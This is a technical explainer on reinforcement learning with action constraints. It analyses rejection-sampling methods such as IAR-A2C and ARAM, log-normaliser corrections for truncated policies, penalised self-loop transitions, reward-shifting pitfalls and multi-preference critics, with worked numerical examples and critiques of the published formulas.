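In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) derived this correction for IAR-A2C (invalid action rejection advantage actor-critic), a method intended for problems such as stationing ambulances and fire engines in a city. In their simulator, a vehicle can move only to a neighbouring district, and the vehicles must stay close enough to work together. Expressing such rules can take exponentially many inequalities, but checking whether one proposed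 allocation follows them is easy. IAR-A2C therefore needs only an *oracle*, a routine that reports whether a given action is valid.

At each step, the method draws a batch of actions from its policy, discards the invalid ones, and executes one of the rest at random. The policy is a normalising flow, a network that transforms random noise into an action through invertible steps. This flow gives only approximate log-probabilities, so Chen and colleagues combine a lower and an upper bound on them.

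The l valid actions in the batch are draws from π†, so their average score estimates the correction, ∇log Z, without calculating Z. However, the printed algorithm incorrectly weights each valid draw's score by S/l², where S is the batch size, instead of 1/l. The error comes from a lemma that divides a sum by the number of valid draws instead of the total number of draws. With 64 draws, 16 of them valid, the printed correction is four times too large.

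In the largest constrained task, with 1,000 possible allocations, IAR-A2C queried the oracle about 64 times per step, compared with 1,000 times for masking. It needed more training steps to converge than masking did, but took about a tenth of the elapsed time. It executed no invalid actions.

Chen and colleagues also ran the method without the correction, in a task with 729 allocations. The number of valid draws per batch fell rapidly, and the program can crash when a batch contains none. The derivation suggests this could happen because the omitted term points in the direction that raises Z, so an uncorrected update lowers Z whenever the estimated advantages average below zero. The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because if the code follows the printed algorithm, its excess correction pushes Z upwards in the same cases and may account for part of the difference between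 the corrected and uncorrected runs.

Estimating the correction from accepted draws takes many proposals when Z is small. In the Gaussian example, 16 accepted draws require about 700 proposals. The average over those 16 draws has a standard error of 0.085, which is too large to reliably give the sign of a score as small as −0.073, but the estimated correction still removes nearly all of the false +2.3.

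### Formulas and approximations for log Z

Soft actor-critic (SAC) needs the value of log Z as well as its gradient, because its entropy bonus uses the log-probability of each action. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz and colleagues used the untruncated log-probability in their truncation method, and reported that the method performed worse and took longer to compute than their two other masks. Their 2025 paper replaces the untruncated log-probability with several estimates, which depend on the shape of the feasible set.

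If C(s) is a box and the policy draws each component independently, Z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities F(h) − F(l), one for each component with limits l and h. The log-probability and its gradient are then exact. The entropy of a truncated Gaussian component is also exact:

H = ½ log(2πeσ²) + log Z − (uφ(u) − vφ(v)) / (2Z),

where v = (l − μ)/σ and u = (h − μ)/σ are the standardised limits and φ is the standard normal density. For the Gaussian with mean −2 and a ≥ 0, this gives an entropy of 0.009, compared with 1.42 before truncation.

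If SAC uses log π instead of log π†, it overstates this entropy by −log Z. For the example policy, its average estimate is 3.79 instead of 0.009. If the mean moves further away, to −3, the estimate rises to 6.34 while the true entropy falls to −0.26 (entropy can be negative for continuous distributions). The critic therefore overvalues states where the policy fits the constraints badly.

For a polytope or another convex set, Z usually has no closed formula. Stolz and colleagues replace the set with a box, to which the exact formulas apply. They consider three versions:

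- an *outer* box, the smallest one that contains the set;
- an *inner* box, the one inside the set whose sides have the largest geometric mean;
- a *combined* estimate, which in d dimensions gives the outer value a weight of 1/2ᵈ and the inner value the rest.

The true Z lies between the inner and outer values, which can be far apart. For Reacher's disc and a policy centred on (0.5, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true Z is 0.0018, while the outer box gives 0.0028, the inner box 0.0003 and the combined estimate 0.0009. The boxes affect only the learner's estimates. The sampler still uses the exact set, so a poor box cannot make the controller execute an infeasible action.

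On random polytopes in 2 to 6 dimensions, the combined estimate had the lowest median error, and the outer box had the highest above 2 dimensions. The boxes also take time to compute, because for a polytope in d dimensions, the outer box requires solving 2d linear programs and the inner box requires solving a second-order cone program, which is a somewhat harder kind of optimisation.

A non-convex set can be approximated by a union of non-overlapping boxes. If box i contains probability Zᵢ, then Z is the sum of the Zᵢ, and box i has the weight wᵢ = Zᵢ/Z. The entropy of the truncated policy is

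H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢ Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the entropy within box i. Stolz and colleagues print this formula without the wᵢ in the second sum, and their proof drops the weights in its last steps. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 exposes the error. Its entropy is 0. Cutting the interval in half gives two weights of ½ and two entropies of −log 2, so the correct formula yields log 2 − log 2 = 0, whereas the printed one yields −log 2. The benchmark results don't depend on this formula, because those experiments used only single boxes and polytopes. The number of boxes needed also grows exponentially with the dimension.

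### Differentiating through the sampler

SAC's actor update also requires the derivative of the sampled action with respect to the network's outputs. *Reparameterisation* provides this by writing the action as a = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. The derivative of a with respect to μ is then 1, so the critic's slope at a indicates which way to move μ.

When the feasible set is a box, the formula that maps a uniform random number to a truncated draw is directly differentiable. For other sets, Stolz and colleagues apply a = μ + σε to the rejection sampler's accepted draws. They extend this to the random walk in their hybrid sampler by shifting and rescaling the feasible set, running the walk on standard Gaussian noise, and transforming the result back.

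This produces actions with the right distribution, but the gradient needs another correction if the program treats the accepted noise as fixed. The range of accepted ε depends on μ. In the Gaussian example, only ε ≥ 2 is accepted, and this limit changes with μ. A small increase in μ raises the average executed action by only 0.114 times that increase, whereas the fixed-noise derivative is 1. If the critic rises linearly with the action, the update is therefore almost nine times too large. In several dimensions, the error can differ between directions and so change the gradient's direction. The box formula avoids this problem because its uniform random number does not depend on μ.

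### Results on three benchmarks

Stolz and colleagues tested their estimates with SAC and PPO, training each variant ten times. In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D, an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In Quadrotor, a drone moving in a vertical plane must hold a position despite disturbances. In each task, the feasible sets guarantee safety and are represented as either boxes or polytopes. The uncorrected variants sampled from the same truncated policies but trained with the log-probability and entropy of π.

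| Task | Algorithm | Best variants | Uncorrected variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker-2D | SAC and PPO | Polytope with outer box; exact formulas on boxes also high | Struggle to learn |
| Seeker-3D | SAC and PPO | SAC on polytopes with outer box | Fail to learn |
| Quadrotor | PPO | Exact formulas on boxes | Boxes: fail after early progress. Polytopes: slightly better than the three approximations |
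| Quadrotor | SAC | Exact formulas on boxes; polytope with inner box | Boxes: do not learn. Polytopes: stop improving early |

The comparison on boxes isolates the effect of the correction best, because the formulas are exact and the sampler is the same with and without it. The correction helped in all three tasks. Comparisons between boxes and polytopes are harder to interpret because the two representations allow different actions.

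The outer box often gave the highest returns, although it estimated Z least accurately. Stolz and colleagues suggest this is because it avoids numerical problems when the feasible set contains very little probability. Another possible reason is that the score depends on ∇log Z, so an estimate of Z that is off by a constant factor still gives the right gradient. Measuring the gradient's error would be more informative than measuring the error in Z.

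PPO on Quadrotor is an exception, as the uncorrected polytope version slightly outperformed all three approximations. This may have happened because PPO weights each score by an estimated advantage. If those estimates averaged close to zero in most states, the errors from omitting the term would have mostly cancelled, while the box approximations added errors of their own. The experiments do not test this explanation.

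Stolz and colleagues attribute the failures of the uncorrected variants partly to gradients that point the wrong way, as in the Gaussian example. They also suggest that executed actions often have very low probability under π, which could make the gradient small. This second explanation doesn't fit a Gaussian policy, whose score with respect to the mean grows with the distance between the action and the mean, and the uncorrected gradient in the example is about 30 times too large.

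These results cover action spaces of only two or three dimensions, and the experiments compare truncated policies only with one another.

### No incentive to raise the acceptance probability

Even an exact gradient provides no incentive to make feasible draws more common, because the return depends on π only through the truncated policy π†, and very different proposal policies can have the same truncated policy. For example, suppose the vehicle steers left, straight into the post or right with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If these change to 0.06, 0.9 and 0.04, the executed actions still go left 60% of the time, but the sampler needs ten draws on average instead of two.

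Huang and Ontañón measured a related effect when they trained with a mask and then removed it. The return on the 24×24 map fell from 40 to 17, and the agent selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 actions. A policy trained this way still needs its mask or sampler after training. Hung and colleagues' ARAM instead adds the rejected draws to the training data as penalised transitions.

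## Turning rejected actions into penalised transitions

A learner that trains only on executed actions has no incentive to reduce the number of rejected draws. Hung and colleagues create one by changing the decision process. In their AUTO-MDP (augmented unconstrained two-objective MDP), every draw from the proposal policy counts as a step, including those the controller rejects.

They build it from the original process (S, A, P, γ, r, C) in four moves:

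1. The states S, the actions A and the discount factor γ stay as they are.
2. A feasible action a leads to the next state with the original probabilities P and earns the pair of rewards [r(s, a), 0].
3. An infeasible action leads back to the same state with probability one, which makes a *self-loop*, and earns [0, −K], where K is a positive constant.
4. The feasible set C drops out of the tuple. A policy may now choose any action in A, and C(s) matters only through the rewards and transitions above.

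Each policy then has two Q values, one for the task reward and one for the violation penalty. A *preference vector* λ = (λ_r, λ_c), two non-negative weights that sum to one, combines them:

Q_λ(s, a; π) = λ_r Q_r(s, a; π) + λ_c Q_c(s, a; π).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP whose single reward is λ_r·r(s, a) for a feasible action and −λ_c·K for an infeasible one.

Suppose the vehicle approaching the post draws "straight", "straight" and "left". Only the left turn is executed in the environment, but the AUTO-MDP contains two penalised self-loops followed by the left turn. Hung and colleagues use λ = (0.9, 0.1) when they test a trained policy, and they tried K = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With this λ and K = 0.1, the penalty for each self-loop is 0.01.

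The self-loop is a modelling device and does not describe how the environment reacts to a forbidden action. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that simulators in this field accept only feasible actions and terminate when they receive an infeasible one. The learner never has to send an infeasible action, because it knows the next state and reward of a self-loop in advance and can record the transition as soon as the membership test fails.

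### The role of the penalty

The membership test enforces the constraint, so the controller would execute only feasible actions even if the penalty K were zero. No value of K could replace the test. The penalty affects only the acceptance probability p(s), and therefore the number of draws.

Even without a penalty, a self-loop lowers the discounted return, because it delays all later rewards by one step. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) studies systems that reject a dangerous action, leave the state unchanged and return a reward of zero. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action under the best later behaviour, then gives a rejected action the value γ·max Q, where γ is the discount factor. If the best feasible action is worth 10 and γ = 0.99, a rejected action is worth 9.9.

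Seurin and colleagues argue that a neural network needs many transitions to learn such a small difference. They tested this in a maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any one room. A standard deep Q-network reached the exit only 20% of the time and often kept proposing forbidden actions. They added a loss that pushes the value of every forbidden action at least 0.1 below the value of every valid one.

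That ordering is stricter than the task requires. In a maze, a step in the wrong direction costs two steps, one there and one back, whereas a rejected action costs only one. The rejected action therefore deserves the higher value. The AUTO-MDP subtracts λ_c·K from a rejected draw and leaves the ordering to the Bellman equation. If the best feasible action in a state has the combined value Q_max, one rejected draw before it loses

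(1 − γ)·Q_max + λ_c·K.

With Q_max = 10, a rejected draw loses 0.1 through delay and 0.01 through the penalty. The gap can be much larger in Ant, where ARAM's return is about 5,000, or 5 per step if episodes last 1,000 steps. At that rate, a rejected draw loses about 4.5 in weighted reward through delay, 450 times the penalty. This may explain why Hung and colleagues found that ARAM's results in Ant hardly changed between K = 0.05 and K = 0.2.

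The penalty matters most when there is little reward to delay, such as early in a task with sparse rewards. Even then, ARAM depends less on its penalty than do the agents Huang and Ontañón trained with penalties alone, because its sampler supplies a feasible action at every environment step unless it runs out of attempts.

### Why the proposal policy's density is correct here

A learner that trains only on executed actions needs the correction −∇log Z. In the AUTO-MDP, the recorded actions include the rejected draws, so they follow the proposal policy π and the correct score is ∇log π. The log-probability under the truncated policy π† would be undefined for a rejected action, because π† gives it zero density. Hung and colleagues therefore use log π in both the actor and critic losses.

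A short calculation shows how the rejected draws replace the missing term. In a given state, let X be the expected Q_λ of an accepted draw and W the value of a rejected one. W is the same for every infeasible action, because each earns −K and leads back to the same state. The value of the state is

V = pX + (1 − p)W.

If the Q values are held fixed, as in a policy gradient update, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

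∇V = p∇X + (X − W)∇p.

Since X is an average under the truncated policy, ∇X is the truncated policy's gradient, including the correction for Z. The additional term (X − W)∇p raises the acceptance probability whenever an accepted draw is worth more on average than a rejected one. An algorithm can obtain both effects without calculating Z or its gradient.

This result holds for the exact gradient, but SAC estimates the gradient from the critic's slope at the drawn action. Since every infeasible action has the value W, the true Q function is flat outside the feasible set and changes abruptly at its edge. For the Reacher policy centred on (0.5, 0), about 99.8% of draws fall in the flat region, where the true slope is zero and so doesn't indicate the disc's direction.

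A neural critic smooths the abrupt edge into a slope, which SAC's actor probably follows. A penalty that grew with the distance to C(s) would give a slope everywhere, but calculating that distance would require the projection that ARAM is designed to avoid. A constant penalty requires only checking whether the action is in C(s).

### The equivalence proposition and its proof

Hung and colleagues prove that an optimal feasible policy remains optimal after the augmentation. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original process among the policies that use only feasible actions. Then, for every preference vector λ, π* is also optimal in the AUTO-MDP among all policies, including those that choose infeasible actions.

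The proof works by contradiction:

1. Fix λ and take a deterministic policy π_λ that is optimal in the AUTO-MDP. Suppose it chooses an infeasible action in some state s̄.
2. The self-loop leads back to s̄, where π_λ makes the same choice again. The penalty repeats for ever, so the policy's value in s̄ is −λ_c·K(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −λ_c·K/(1 − γ).
3. Since C(s̄) is never empty, it contains some feasible action a. Taking a once and following π_λ afterwards is worth at least λ_r·r(s̄, a) − γλ_c·K/(1 − γ), because with non-negative rewards nothing is worse than a penalty at every later step.
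4. The reward r(s̄, a) is at least zero and γ is less than one, so the value in step 3 is higher than the value in step 2. Switching to a would improve π_λ, which contradicts its optimality.

With λ = (0.9, 0.1), K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, proposing infeasible actions forever has a value of −1, while taking one feasible action with zero reward, followed by the worst possible future, has a value of −0.99.

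The written proof ends there, but the proposition needs one more step. A policy that uses only feasible actions never incurs the penalty, so its value in the AUTO-MDP is λ_r times its original return. The feasible policies therefore rank in the same order in both processes, with π* first.

Hung and colleagues also say that the two processes have the same set of optimal policies. This stronger claim requires both weights to be positive. With λ = (0, 1), every feasible policy has value zero, the highest possible, so an arm that never moves is as good as one that reaches its target. With λ = (1, 0), rejections carry no penalty, so in a state from which the arm can earn no reward, proposing infeasible actions forever has the same value as the best feasible policy.

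### Negative rewards

Step 4 of the proof requires non-negative rewards, but no step uses an upper limit. Hung and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and argue that this loses no generality, because a designer can rescale any bounded reward to that range.

Suppose every feasible action earns −1, as in a task that charges for time, and keep λ = (0.9, 0.1), K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The two options are then worth:

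- acting feasibly for ever: −0.9/(1 − 0.99) = −90;
- proposing infeasible actions for ever: −0.1 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −1.

The optimal policy of the AUTO-MDP now avoids the task by never proposing a feasible action, so the equivalence fails. The membership test still blocks every forbidden action, but training pushes the acceptance probability towards zero, and the controller ends up executing its fallback action at almost every step.

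A larger penalty restores the equivalence. If r_min is the lowest reward of any feasible action and is negative, a policy that always acts feasibly is worth at least −λ_r·|r_min|/(1 − γ) in every state. Proposing infeasible actions for ever is worth −λ_c·K/(1 − γ). The feasible policy is therefore better everywhere if

λ_c·K > λ_r·|r_min|.

In the example, K must exceed 9. With K = 10, the infeasible option is worth −100 and loses to −90.

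This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because a single low reward does no harm if high rewards follow it. In each state, the infeasible option only needs to be worse than the best feasible return. However, a designer rarely knows those returns before training, while r_min often follows from the reward definition.

Negative rewards also undermine the words "for every preference vector". Since λ_r = 1 − λ_c, the condition is equivalent to

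λ_c > |r_min|/(K + |r_min|).

With r_min = −1 and K = 0.1, λ_c must exceed 0.91 to satisfy the condition. ARAM trains a single policy for many preference vectors. If it draws these vectors uniformly, about 91% of them fail the condition. Raising K to 10 reduces this share to 9%, but no finite K satisfies the condition for every vector.

Three of the eight tasks have negative returns: about −4.8 in Reacher, −1,650 with three bicycle stations and −15,100 with five. Hung and colleagues do not list reward rescaling among ARAM's settings. Yet ARAM's valid action rates in these tasks were 0.98, 0.72 and 0.77, so the policies still proposed mostly feasible actions. The training code may rescale the rewards, or the learner may never have come close to the exact optimum. The second explanation is plausible because ARAM uses fewer penalised transitions in its updates as training goes on.

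### Shifting the rewards

Another way to restore the equivalence is to add a constant b to the reward of every feasible action, so that none of these rewards is negative. If the task never ends, this adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every feasible policy and leaves their order unchanged. In the example above, b = 1 turns each reward of −1 into 0, so acting feasibly has a return of 0, which is higher than −1.

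The shift must not apply to the self-loops, or both options would gain the same amount and the infeasible one would still rank higher. In a task that never ends, adding b to the feasible rewards has the same effect on the ranking as adding λ_r·b to the penalty λ_c·K.

Shifting can change the best behaviour if episodes can end early. Imagine a robot in a maze that pays 1 for each step it walks and 0.5 for each step it waits in a charging bay. The episode ends when it reaches the exit, five steps from the bay. With γ = 0.99, the task returns before and after adding 1 to each reward are:

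| Behaviour | Original return | After adding 1 to each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | −4.9 | 0 |
| Wait in the bay for ever | −50 | 50 |

The shift changes the robot's best policy from leaving to waiting for ever, because the robot earns the added constant on each extra step before the episode ends.

The theory of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to make learning easier, shows how to avoid this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem that adding rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the *potential* Φ is a function of the state, preserves the optimal policies. In tasks with an end, setting Φ to zero in every terminal state is enough for this to hold.

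A constant shift b corresponds to Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state. On the last step, Φ(s′) is zero, so the formula adds b/(1 − γ) instead of b. For the maze robot, this adds 100 to the reward for the step through the exit. Leaving is then worth 95.1 and waiting 50, so leaving ranks above waiting again, as it did originally.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related problem with rewards learned from preferences, where an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to make the task endless by adding zero-reward transitions from the final state to itself. If a designer then shifts all the other rewards by b, these added transitions need the same shift, which adds up to the same discounted total of b/(1 − γ).

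Raising K is simpler than either remedy because it leaves the task reward unchanged. The condition λ_c·K > λ_r·|r_min| is sufficient whether or not episodes end early, since ending early can only reduce the total cost of acting feasibly. With K = 10, the maze robot incurs a weighted cost of 4.4 if it goes to the exit and 100 if it proposes infeasible actions forever.

### The effect of the entropy bonus

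The proposition concerns policies that maximise reward exactly, but SAC also maximises entropy. The optimal policy under SAC's objective gives each action a density proportional to exp(Q_λ(s, a)/α), where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and Q_λ includes future entropy bonuses. This density is positive everywhere, so even a perfectly trained policy sometimes proposes infeasible actions.

Their share depends on α and on the size of the feasible set. Suppose every feasible torque pair in Reacher earns a reward of 0.5 and leaves the arm in an equivalent state. With λ = (0.9, 0.1) and K = 0.1, an accepted draw is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.46 more than a rejected one. The disc has an area of 0.157, and the rest of the square has an area of 3.843, so

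p/(1 − p) = (0.157/3.843)·exp(0.46/α).

This gives p = 0.998 for α = 0.05 but only 0.29 for α = 0.2, so in the second case the sampler needs more than three draws on average even at the optimum. Without the penalty, p would be 0.28, so K has little effect at this size.

The bonus can outweigh the penalty because the AUTO-MDP gives it for every draw, including rejected ones. A policy that is uniform over the whole square has an entropy of 1.39, compared with −1.85 for a policy uniform over the disc. At α = 0.2, the wider policy therefore receives 0.65 more in bonus per draw, which is 65 times the penalty for a rejection.

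### How self-loops distort values

Rejections take no environment steps, but each one costs a discount step in the AUTO-MDP. The learner therefore undervalues positive rewards that lie beyond a state where it needs many draws. To find the size of this effect, substitute the value of a rejected draw, W = −λ_c·K + γV, into V = pX + (1 − p)W. Solving for V gives

V = [pX − (1 − p)λ_c·K] / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

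If rejections had neither a penalty nor a discount, V would equal X, the expected value after acceptance. The AUTO-MDP instead multiplies X by p/[1 − γ(1 − p)], the average of γ raised to the number of rejections, and then subtracts the expected penalties. At γ = 0.99, the factor on X is:

| Acceptance probability p | Mean rejections per action | Factor on X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.999 |
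| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.09 |

The distortion is small in a single state with moderate p, but it accumulates over a trajectory. If p is 0.5 in every state and each accepted action earns the same reward, only half of the steps in the AUTO-MDP yield a reward, so the total value halves. The discounting also shortens the learner's horizon, the number of environment steps over which rewards count substantially. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 1 + 99p steps, which is 100 at p = 1, about 50 at p = 0.5 and about 2 at p = 0.01.

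A distorted value can make the learner choose the wrong route. Suppose one route goes through a narrow gap, where p = 0.01 and X = 10, and another crosses open ground, where p = 1 and X = 6. With λ_c·K = 0.01, the learner values the gap at 4.5 and prefers the open ground, although the gap would bring more reward in the environment. If training raises p in the gap to 0.1, the gap's value rises to 9.1 and the learner prefers it. But a learner that avoids the gap collects few draws there to learn from.

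Stolz and colleagues describe ARAM's objective as an incentive to follow trajectories with large feasible sets. This incentive is present during training and at SAC's optimum, where the entropy bonus keeps p below one. It disappears at the proposition's exact optimum, where p = 1 in every state the policy visits and V equals X.

Negative rewards reverse the distortion. If X = −90 and p = 0.01, the learner values the state at about −46, so a poor fit to the constraints looks like an advantage. This is a milder form of the failure in which the policy proposes infeasible actions forever.

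Hung and colleagues discount every draw, but a learner could leave the self-loops undiscounted. The value would then be

V = X − λ_c·K(1 − p)/p,

which subtracts the penalty once for each expected rejection and does not shrink X. The gap with p = 0.01 would be worth 9.0, more than the open ground. Proposing infeasible actions for ever would have a value of minus infinity, so even negative rewards could not make it attractive. However, the penalty alone would then have to raise the acceptance probability, which makes the choice of K more important. Learning could also become less stable, because discounting is what makes errors in the critic's estimates shrink from one Bellman update to the next, and an undiscounted self-loop passes them on in full.

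## Training on task reward and violation penalty together

ARAM trains a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) on the AUTO-MDP, the augmented process in which a rejected action leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty. The actor and critic both take the preference vector λ = (λ_r, λ_c) as an extra input, so the same two networks can be used for every weighting of task reward against penalty. This makes ARAM a *multi-objective* reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns for many weightings of several rewards.

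### The training loop

Hung and colleagues repeat five steps:

1. Draw a preference vector λ. They suggest a uniform distribution, which amounts to picking λ_r at random between 0 and 1 and setting λ_c = 1 − λ_r.
2. Draw actions from the proposal policy π(·|s; λ) until one is feasible, and execute it.
3. Store the executed action as (s, a, r, 0, s′) in a *real* buffer, and each rejected draw as (s, a, 0, −K, s) in a separate *augmented* buffer.
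4. Draw a batch of transitions from both buffers.
5. Update the critic, then the actor.

If the vehicle approaching the post samples "straight" twice, which is infeasible, and then "left", which is feasible, the learner adds two entries to the augmented buffer and one to the real buffer. This is hard to see from the printed pseudocode, which samples from the truncated policy and then tests whether the action is feasible, even though that policy only produces feasible actions. The caption of the training diagram gives an order that works, in which the learner stores a penalised transition for each infeasible draw and then samples again.

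Hung and colleagues do not state a limit on the number of draws in step 2 during training. If the sampler gets stuck there, the penalties can't help, because they affect the policy only in step 5, which the loop reaches only after step 2 succeeds. Stolz and colleagues object to ARAM's lack of a time guarantee. Hung and colleagues describe a projection step as a safeguard, but it is part of their tests of trained policies. Anyone who reuses their released code should check it for a limit and a fallback action before connecting it to a physical robot.

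### The critic and actor losses

For each state and action, the critic outputs a vector of two numbers, one for task reward and one for penalty. Its training target is also a vector,

y = r(s, a) + γV(s′; λ), with V(s′; λ) = E[Q(s′, a′; λ) − α log π(a′|s′; λ)·(1, 1)],

where r(s, a) is the pair of rewards in the buffer and a′ is a fresh draw from the proposal policy. A *target network* supplies the Q values in V. It is a slow copy of the critic that moves 0.5% of the way towards it at each update, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.

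The critic minimises

J_Q = E[⟨λ, Q(s, a; λ) − y⟩²],

where ⟨λ, x⟩ stands for λ_r x_r + λ_c x_c. In words, it weights the errors in the two components by λ, adds them and squares the sum. The actor minimises

J_π = E[α log π(a|s; λ) − ⟨λ, Q(s, a; λ)⟩],

with a drawn afresh from the proposal policy. This loss falls when the policy chooses actions with a higher weighted value, and also when it spreads its probability more widely. The two weights sum to one, so the entropy bonus counts only once, and for a fixed λ both formulas reduce to the ordinary losses of SAC.

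Suppose λ = (0.9, 0.1), K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and V is (5.0, −0.2) both in the vehicle's current state and in the state after a left turn. If the left turn earns 0.5, its target is (5.45, −0.198), with a weighted value of 4.885. The rejected action "straight" has the target (4.95, −0.298), with a weighted value of 4.425. The left turn's weighted value is 0.46 higher, so the actor learns to prefer it.

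The buffers store the two rewards separately and unweighted, so the learner can reuse a transition collected under one preference vector to train the networks for any other.

### Why one network covers every preference

A designer could instead fix one λ and train ordinary SAC. Hung and colleagues warn that if λ_r is much larger than λ_c, the penalty may be too weak to raise the acceptance probability, and if λ_r is much smaller, the policy may become overcautious and earn little reward. Finding a good value by trial and error requires a full training run for each candidate.

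This reason concerns the learning process, because the equivalence proposition implies that the best feasible policy is the same for every λ. In most multi-objective problems, such as running fast while using little energy, each weighting has its own best policy, and the user needs all of them. ARAM's user needs only one good policy, such as the one for the test vector (0.9, 0.1).

The extremes may also behave differently from how they are described. In the vehicle example, the gap between an accepted and a rejected draw is λ_r·r + λ_c·K, where r is the reward for the accepted action. Moving weight from task reward to penalty widens this gap only if K is larger than r. With r = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the gap shrinks from 0.46 at λ = (0.9, 0.1) to 0.30 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.14 at (0.1, 0.9). A designer who raises the penalty weight to get more feasible draws could weaken the incentive to propose them,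 because the task reward that a rejection delays now has less weight.

How much this matters depends on the entropy weight α, which Hung and colleagues do not list among their settings. If α stays fixed, the entropy bonus has more influence as the gap shrinks, and the policy becomes more random. Many versions of SAC adjust α during training, which would offset part of the effect.

### What the stored critics add

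ARAM's implementation builds on an earlier algorithm from the same group. Hung, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Pensieve*, keep copies of the critic from earlier in training, which they call *snapshots*, in a "Q replay buffer". In the actor's loss, they replace the weighted value ⟨λ, Q(s, a; λ)⟩ with

max ⟨λ, Q′(s, a; λ′)⟩,

taken over the stored critics Q′ and a small set of preference vectors λ′ that includes λ itself. Here λ′ selects a policy, and λ determines how much that policy's results are worth for the current purpose.

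Suppose the vehicle's current critic values a left turn at 4 for λ = (0.9, 0.1). A snapshot estimates that a policy trained for λ′ = (0.5, 0.5) would collect a task return of 7 and a penalty of −1 after the same turn. At the current weights, that outcome is worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 1 = 6.2. The actor uses this higher value, so it can benefit from a route that a policy with different weights has found.

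The experiments in *Q-Pensieve* used four stored critics and five preference vectors, so the maximum ranges over about 20 values. These values take memory and computation but no new environment steps. Hung and colleagues do not say how many snapshots ARAM uses, and their printed actor loss omits the maximum.

Hung, Huang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact values, this scheme converges to a policy that is optimal for every λ. This holds because an actor that improves on the best of several known policies at each step does at least as well as any one of them. However, neural critics make errors, and the maximum of 20 estimates tends to be too high.

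ARAM's critic loss could add to this problem, because errors in the two components can cancel. At λ′ = (0.9, 0.1), an error of −0.1 in the task value and +0.9 in the penalty value gives a weighted error of zero, so the loss does not correct either one. If the actor uses this critic for λ = (0.5, 0.5), the weighted value is 0.4 too high. The loss printed in *Q-Pensieve* squares each component's error before weighting it, which gives 0.09 for the same errors, so it pushes the critic to reduce them.

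The strongest evidence for sharing across preferences is a comparison of *Q-Pensieve* with 19 separate SAC models, each trained for a different fixed weighting of two objectives. The SAC models took 28.5 million environment steps in total, while *Q-Pensieve* took 1.5 million for all the weightings and reached comparable or better returns. Removing the stored critics lowered both the weighted returns and the *hypervolume*, a measure of how large a range of outcomes the policies cover. However, results with the stored critics sometimes fluctuated late in training.

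In another experiment, SAC trained normally for 100,000 steps and then switched to snapshots from a second model that was training in parallel. The switch helped SAC leave poor policies in two tasks. This shows that another model's critics can be useful, but it doesn't show that they save environment steps, because the second model needed steps of its own. None of these experiments involved rejected draws.

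### How much learning goes to rejected draws

Separate buffers let the designer decide how often the learner trains on rejected draws. With a single buffer, their share of each batch would depend on the acceptance probability. When an untrained policy draws Reacher's torques uniformly, 96% of its draws are rejected, so about 246 of the 256 transitions in a batch would be self-loops, and only about 10 would contain information about the arm's movement.

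ARAM takes 20% of each batch from the augmented buffer at first and multiplies this share by 0.9 at intervals of 10,000. If the interval counts environment steps, the schedule is:

| Environment steps | Share of the batch | Rejected draws among 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 51 |
| 100,000 | 7.0% | 18 |
| 200,000 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 400,000 | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.001 |

In a run of a million steps with one update per step, rejected draws make up about 2% of all the samples used, and half of them are used in the first 66,000 steps. From about 380,000 steps onwards, the schedule gives less than one rejected draw per batch, so a program that rounds down would use none.

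The schedule clearly helps early in training, because it protects the task data when nearly every draw fails. Its benefit later is more doubtful. The trained policy for the five-station bicycle task still had 23% of its raw outputs outside the feasible set, and both losses depend on the critic's estimates for such actions, the actor's loss directly and the critic's through the fresh draw a′ in its target. Once the batches contain almost no rejected draws, little corrects these estimates. If the estimate for an infeasible action drifted upwards, it would push the actor towards that action and raise the estimated values of feasible actions one step earlier.

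Hung and colleagues do not report testing other schedules. A minimum of 5%, or 13 samples per batch, would keep correcting these estimates while only slightly reducing the task data.

### The resources ARAM uses

Counting only environment steps makes ARAM look cheaper than it is, since a rejected draw takes none. The full account has five parts:

| Resource | Amount | What a rejected draw adds |
|---|---|---|
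| Environment steps | One per executed action | Nothing |
| Policy draws and membership tests | On average 1/p(s) per executed action | One of each |
| Gradient updates | Batches of 256 transitions | No extra update, but a possible place in a batch |
| Memory | Two buffers and the stored critics | One buffer entry |
| Network capacity | Two hidden layers of 256 units, shared by all preferences | Nothing directly, but the critic must also value infeasible actions |

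The augmented buffer can fill quickly at the start of training. At Reacher's initial acceptance probability of 0.039, each executed action comes with about 24 rejected draws. If the listed buffer size of a million transitions applies to each buffer, the augmented buffer would fill at that rate after about 41,000 environment steps, compared with a million for the real buffer.

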